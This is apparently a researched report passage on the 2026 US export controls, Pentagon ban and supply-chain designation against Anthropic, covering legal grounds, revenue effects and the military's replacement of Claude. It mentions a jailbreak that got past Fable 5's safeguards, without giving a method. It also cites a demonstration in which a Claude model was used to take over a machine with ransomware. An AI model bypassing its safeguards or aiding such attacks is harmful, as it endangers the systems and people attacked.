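Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter against the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter says Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", as quoted by Kahn (2026).

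These experts support Anthropic's account of the flaw, though many of them use such models at work and had their own reasons to want Fable 5 back. It is unclear how many had read Amazon's report. Their claim about the models is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as better than any other model. If the signers were right, Anthropic had oversold the danger in April, but if Anthropic's description was accurate, officials had more reason for alarm than the signers acknowledged.

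Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that in a demonstration he had used a less capable Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. He meant that controlling one model achieves little, but an official could conclude that the weaker models also need more attention.

Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's own tester, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But CAISI had rejected the company's first changes. The two judgments are compatible if the safeguards were strong overall but had one hole that CAISI wanted closed properly.

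### The reason in Lutnick's letter

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

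The ban's breadth makes sense only if Lutnick wanted the models offline altogether, as he reportedly told Amodei. A risk from Chinese and Russian intelligence doesn't explain why the ban also covered people such as Canadian accountants, and a ban on foreigners doesn't stop American criminals from using a jailbreak. If Lutnick did want the models offline, the stated legal ground was partly a pretext, though possibly for another security reason. Officials who sincerely feared Fable 5 had no obvious power to recall it, so they may have used export controls as the closest power they had.

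The order also covered Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak was of Fable 5. The earlier quarrel over Glasswing explains Mythos 5's inclusion better than the jailbreak does. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The basis for their suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic says the White House did not raise it in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

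Lawyers doubted that the order was valid, because using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. The government's best counterargument is that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. Lawfare suggests another, that dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

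### Amazon and the Pentagon dispute

Amazon develops its own AI models, so it competes with Anthropic, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in the company and stood to lose from a shutdown. Jassy's motive matters less than what officials did with his warning. He told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's, but the government decided to act against Anthropic alone.

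The D.C. Circuit had heard Anthropic's case against the Pentagon 24 days before the letter. Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection. Some facts support their denials. The June order came from a different department, Bessent and Wiles had been working to repair relations with the company, and the published parts of the letter contain nothing like the insults in the February posts.

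Anonymous remarks from officials suggest that the history still mattered. "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor," one told Axios, adding that some colleagues had wanted to give it a chance. "They screwed us," the official said. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said an "attitude fix" might be enough if nobody could make the model impossible to jailbreak. A better attitude would not make the model itself safer, though a regulator may reasonably trust a cooperative company to handle the next flaw.

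The administration also saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Kahn's follow-up suggests that Anthropic's choice of her may have contributed to the order, but Axios places the complaint after the models became unavailable. The complaint is therefore poor evidence of why Lutnick acted, though it suggests that some officials judged an expert by her politics.

### Whether officials treated rivals alike

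| Model | Could it do what Amazon got from Fable 5? | What US officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Yes, after a bypass | Export controls until June 30 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes, in Anthropic's tests | No known restriction |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Yes, in Anthropic's tests | No known restriction |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | No published test | Asked OpenAI to limit its first release |

GPT-5.5 could do the same things, so if the flaw was the danger, officials treated similar cases differently. An administration official told Axios that the deciding factor was the model's overall ability, that no other model on the market exceeded the level Mythos had set, and that any future model that reached that level would also have to go through the government.

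Later events partly support this. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and released it more widely in July. Officials also left Anthropic's older models alone, which would be odd if they mainly wanted to hurt the company. But officials made a request to OpenAI before its launch, while they issued Anthropic an order with criminal penalties after its launch. Anthropic's reluctance to withdraw Fable 5 and the officials' low opinion of the company may each explain that difference.

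### What ended the controls

Officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, and as far as is publicly known, they kept to that. No report suggests that they asked the company to accept "any lawful use", drop its lawsuits or stop criticizing the government. This is the clearest difference from February, when Hegseth offered to spare Anthropic if it accepted a contract term.

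The settlement raises a doubt about how serious the danger was. The new classifier blocked one narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic expects people to find others. If that jailbreak made Fable 5 too dangerous to leave online on June 12, it is hard to see why blocking it made the model safe by July 1. Perhaps two weeks of testing persuaded officials that the other safeguards were better than they had feared. That would be a sensible reason to relent, but it would also mean that officials had acted before they knew how well those safeguards worked.

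The most likely explanation is that officials were genuinely alarmed, and that their distrust of Anthropic made them quicker to force a shutdown than they would have been with another company. There is much less evidence of a political motive than there was in February.

### What the government has not disclosed

Neither Amazon's report nor the NSA's review of it is public. Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence from the government.

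On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what testing the order was based on, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether the Commerce Department had judged them all by the same standard. Such a comparison would be the best evidence of whether the government singled Anthropic out.

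Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, answered some questions before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on an evaluation of the model's risks, and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such evaluations. He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

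Lutnick sent his letter about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left little time to test Amazon's findings. If that evaluation came before the launch, it is unclear why officials did not object to the release then.

### The testing arrangements that followed

Lutnick's June 30 letter, addressed to Brown rather than Amodei, lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

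Anthropic published more detailed promises. It said it would give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and would assign staff to help with testing. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for joint research.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure. The scale would not bind the government, but it would give both sides more precise criteria to debate than whether a jailbreak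 is "narrow".

These promises apply to Anthropic alone. The June 2 order, which covers the whole industry, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models need special attention and left participation voluntary. Lutnick nonetheless wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Kessler told the committee he expected more rules on releasing such models. Until then, he said, companies know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if its developer does not follow the voluntary process.

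## What the actions did to Anthropic, the military and other suppliers

In March 2026 Anthropic predicted that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars that year, but its sales have multiplied since. The Pentagon relied on Claude in the Iran war and took more than six months to replace it. Contractors have spent money removing Claude from their military work, as the surviving designation requires. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's treatment has made other companies afraid to refuse the government or criticize it.

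### The losses Anthropic forecast

When Anthropic sued on March 9, its executives filed estimates of the damage. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Military work was only a small part of that. Rao thought hundreds of millions of dollars of Pentagon business were at risk, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector, expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million a year. The rest depended on how broadly other customers interpreted the government's orders. Rao thought Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon.

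Some customers had already reduced or paused their business with Anthropic. Paul Smith, the company's chief commercial officer, wrote that a partner had switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project, costing Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract because of the "situation" with the Pentagon, and another customer paused a $15 million contract. The dispute also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. More than 100 business customers had asked how being associated with Anthropic might affect them.

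Smith's examples are the best evidence of harm, because they describe what customers had done. But the two largest sums were sales that Anthropic hoped to make and might not have won anyway. The company also had a reason to emphasize its losses, since it had to show lasting harm to get a preliminary injunction. Four days earlier, Dario Amodei had said publicly that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Both accounts can be true, because Amodei described what the designation legally required and Smith described how nervous customers behaved.

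### Revenue and fundraising

Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $19 billion by March 3, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). In late May the company put the figure at $47 billion, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, but growth had slowed and the company was again making an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

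Rao had also warned that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive to raise money. But several large investment firms led a new funding round in May, and by early November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The ban may still have harmed Anthropic despite this growth. The harm can't be measured because nobody can observe what the company would have earned without the ban. Annualized revenue rose by about $28 billion between early March and late May, so a loss of two or three billion could easily have gone unnoticed. According to The Decoder, much of the growth up to March came from strong demand for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. That demand could have hidden losses elsewhere.

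The later figures do not show that Rao was wrong, because he was estimating what would happen if the government's actions remained in force. Judge Rita Lin blocked most of them 17 days after Anthropic sued, and her injunction may have prevented the losses he feared.

In March the Wedbush analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that "enterprises now put pencils down on projects" involving Claude. Smith's examples show that some companies did stop work, but the halt can't have been general if revenue more than doubled in three months.

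Anthropic's lasting loss is probably in government work. Ramasamy had expected more than half a billion dollars of recurring public-sector revenue in 2026, growing to several billion within five years. The Pentagon's part of that market is still closed to the company. Even if the D.C. Circuit reverses itself, rivals will have had months to establish themselves there.

### What Anthropic told investors

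Anthropic listed the dispute as a risk in its prospectus, saying it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the ban and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that the government could again impose measures like the June export controls. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protection.

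Anthropic also warned investors about political risks. It said it might face investigations, selective enforcement of rules, or worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic has lost money, because companies list almost anything that might go wrong, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding it. But the warnings show that Anthropic still considered the dispute a business risk in October, when it had a strong incentive to reassure buyers of its shares.

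### Claude in the Iran war

The United States attacked Iran the day after President Trump announced the ban. Two sources confirmed to CBS News that the military had used Claude in the attack and was still using it days later (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). By then most parts of the military were using Claude every day together with Palantir's Maven Smart System, sources told the Washington Post, whose report The News International carried.

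The military kept using Claude because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove at once, Abiri writes. This did not violate Trump's order, because he had given the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. The difficulty of removing Claude supports Emil Michael's complaint that the military had come to depend on a single supplier. But commanders also relied on Claude in combat after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that its maker was a security risk.

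### Replacing Claude

On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered the removal of Anthropic's products. She gave Pentagon offices and contractors 180 days to confirm in writing that they had complied, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed by four technology trade groups. She alone could grant temporary exemptions, and only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances".

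Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said on March 17 that it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, but rebuilding everything that people have connected to the old one is hard. For example, analysts may have spent months refining instructions that get useful summaries from Claude, and a new model may respond to the same instructions differently.

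On March 20, a colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marine Corps had decided not to use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The rest of the military took longer. The six months that Trump and Hegseth had allowed ended in late August. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. By early October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

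Outsiders can't check that statement because the systems are classified. Michael said Maven had switched "months ago" but gave no date. If Stanley's estimate was right, the switch can't have begun before mid-April, so Claude was probably part of Maven for at least the first six weeks of the war. It is also unclear whether the October statement covers the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon and had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

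Michael said the change had "been great". According to him, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He was not a neutral judge, but it is plausible that rival models had caught up with Claude by September. In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) had quoted a senior official as saying that they were "just behind" Claude for specialized government work.

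An anonymous official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, where he could not build AI agents or connect a model to his email, so his comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models.

The Pentagon gained from the change, because having several models makes the military less vulnerable to one company's objections, failures or price increases. Michael called relying on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", since any supplier can fall behind its rivals. But the Pentagon could have added other suppliers without banning Anthropic.

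### What agencies and contractors may do now

Lin struck down the February orders and the section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation. Whether a buyer may use Claude therefore depends on whether the work is for the Pentagon.

| Buyer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A civilian agency, such as the State Department | May use Claude, or choose another supplier |
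| A defense contractor, for work on a Pentagon contract | May not use Claude without a rare exemption |
| The same contractor's commercial division | May use Claude, unless the work supports a Pentagon contract or involves controlled government information |

Quartz noted in the spring that Anthropic could work with agencies outside the Pentagon. Lin's August judgment made that position more secure, but it does not require any agency to buy Claude, and officials who know what the president thinks of Anthropic can choose another model.

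Contractors have difficulty deciding what counts as Pentagon work. In March Amodei wrote that the designation applied only to Claude's use "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts. The trade associations read it more broadly, telling the D.C. Circuit that a contractor has to ask whether Claude is involved in "anything we do to perform this contract", including writing and testing software that the military will later use.

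Suppose a company sells versions of the same maintenance software to airlines and the Air Force. Its commercial programmers are allowed to use Claude on the airline version, but if they use it to fix an error in code that both versions share, the Air Force receives the fix too. The trade associations say contractors often can't tell which lines of existing code Claude helped write. A cautious company might stop using Claude for the airline version as well, even though the designation doesn't require it.

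Public statements have added to the confusion. After one of Lin's rulings, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk "for the Defense Industrial Base", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right about the section 4713 designation, but a contractor could easily have thought he meant that the designation covered all of the contractor's business. As late as October, a DefenseScoop article described the label as effectively barring contractors from commercial dealings with Anthropic, a much broader restriction than the order still in force.

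### Companies that dropped Claude

Most of the observed changes in behavior are among Anthropic's customers. In early March, Capital Brief's McNamee, citing CNBC, reported that defense technology companies were dropping Claude. Hegseth had just forbidden the military's contractors to do any business with Anthropic, so these companies may only have been obeying him. The financial technology company that halved its contract is better evidence of fear, because Smith attributed its decision to the dispute itself and mentioned no military work.

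The trade associations told the D.C. Circuit in April that the government's actions had led to canceled contracts and frozen partnerships. They said their members were already paying to rebuild products, and that some needed at least six months to replace Claude. But the associations named no affected company and gave no total, and they were asking the court to rule for Anthropic, so it is hard to judge how widespread the damage was.

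### Have other companies become more cautious?

The broader claims about deterrence are mostly predictions. The trade associations said technology companies "will rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk. In October, 17 former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The group included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, both former national security advisers. They argued that this administration and later ones could punish any company that fell out of favor.

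The former officials know how agencies use such powers, so their warning deserves some weight. But they gave it less than a month after the ruling, too early to observe much of its effect.

So far the largest AI companies have not withdrawn from military work. Several have reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms since the dispute began, perhaps because they feared being treated like Anthropic. In mid-February Axios reported that the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic was setting the tone for its talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

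However, the same report shows that these three companies had already agreed to remove their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. They did so before the government had punished anyone, so the ban can at most help explain the later agreements on classified work. The companies may also have had a reason to hold out. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), they might have feared revolts by their own engineers.

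There is little sign that the industry fell silent. OpenAI, employees of rival companies and many security experts publicly opposed at least one of the actions against Anthropic. Anthropic told investors that it expects to keep supporting political groups and speaking about AI policy. Some companies may have let trade associations speak for them because they were afraid to criticize the Pentagon themselves, but companies often speak through trade associations in ordinary lawsuits too.

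These examples can't show how many people kept quiet, because a researcher who decides not to sign a letter leaves no public trace, and neither does a company that removes a restriction from its draft terms before the Pentagon sees them. CCIA, one of the four trade associations, advised technology vendors in October to pay close attention to the D.C. Circuit's broad definition of a supply chain risk. Comparing vendors' government contracts from before and after February 2026 would be the best way to see if they respond by weakening their terms, but most of those contracts are not public.
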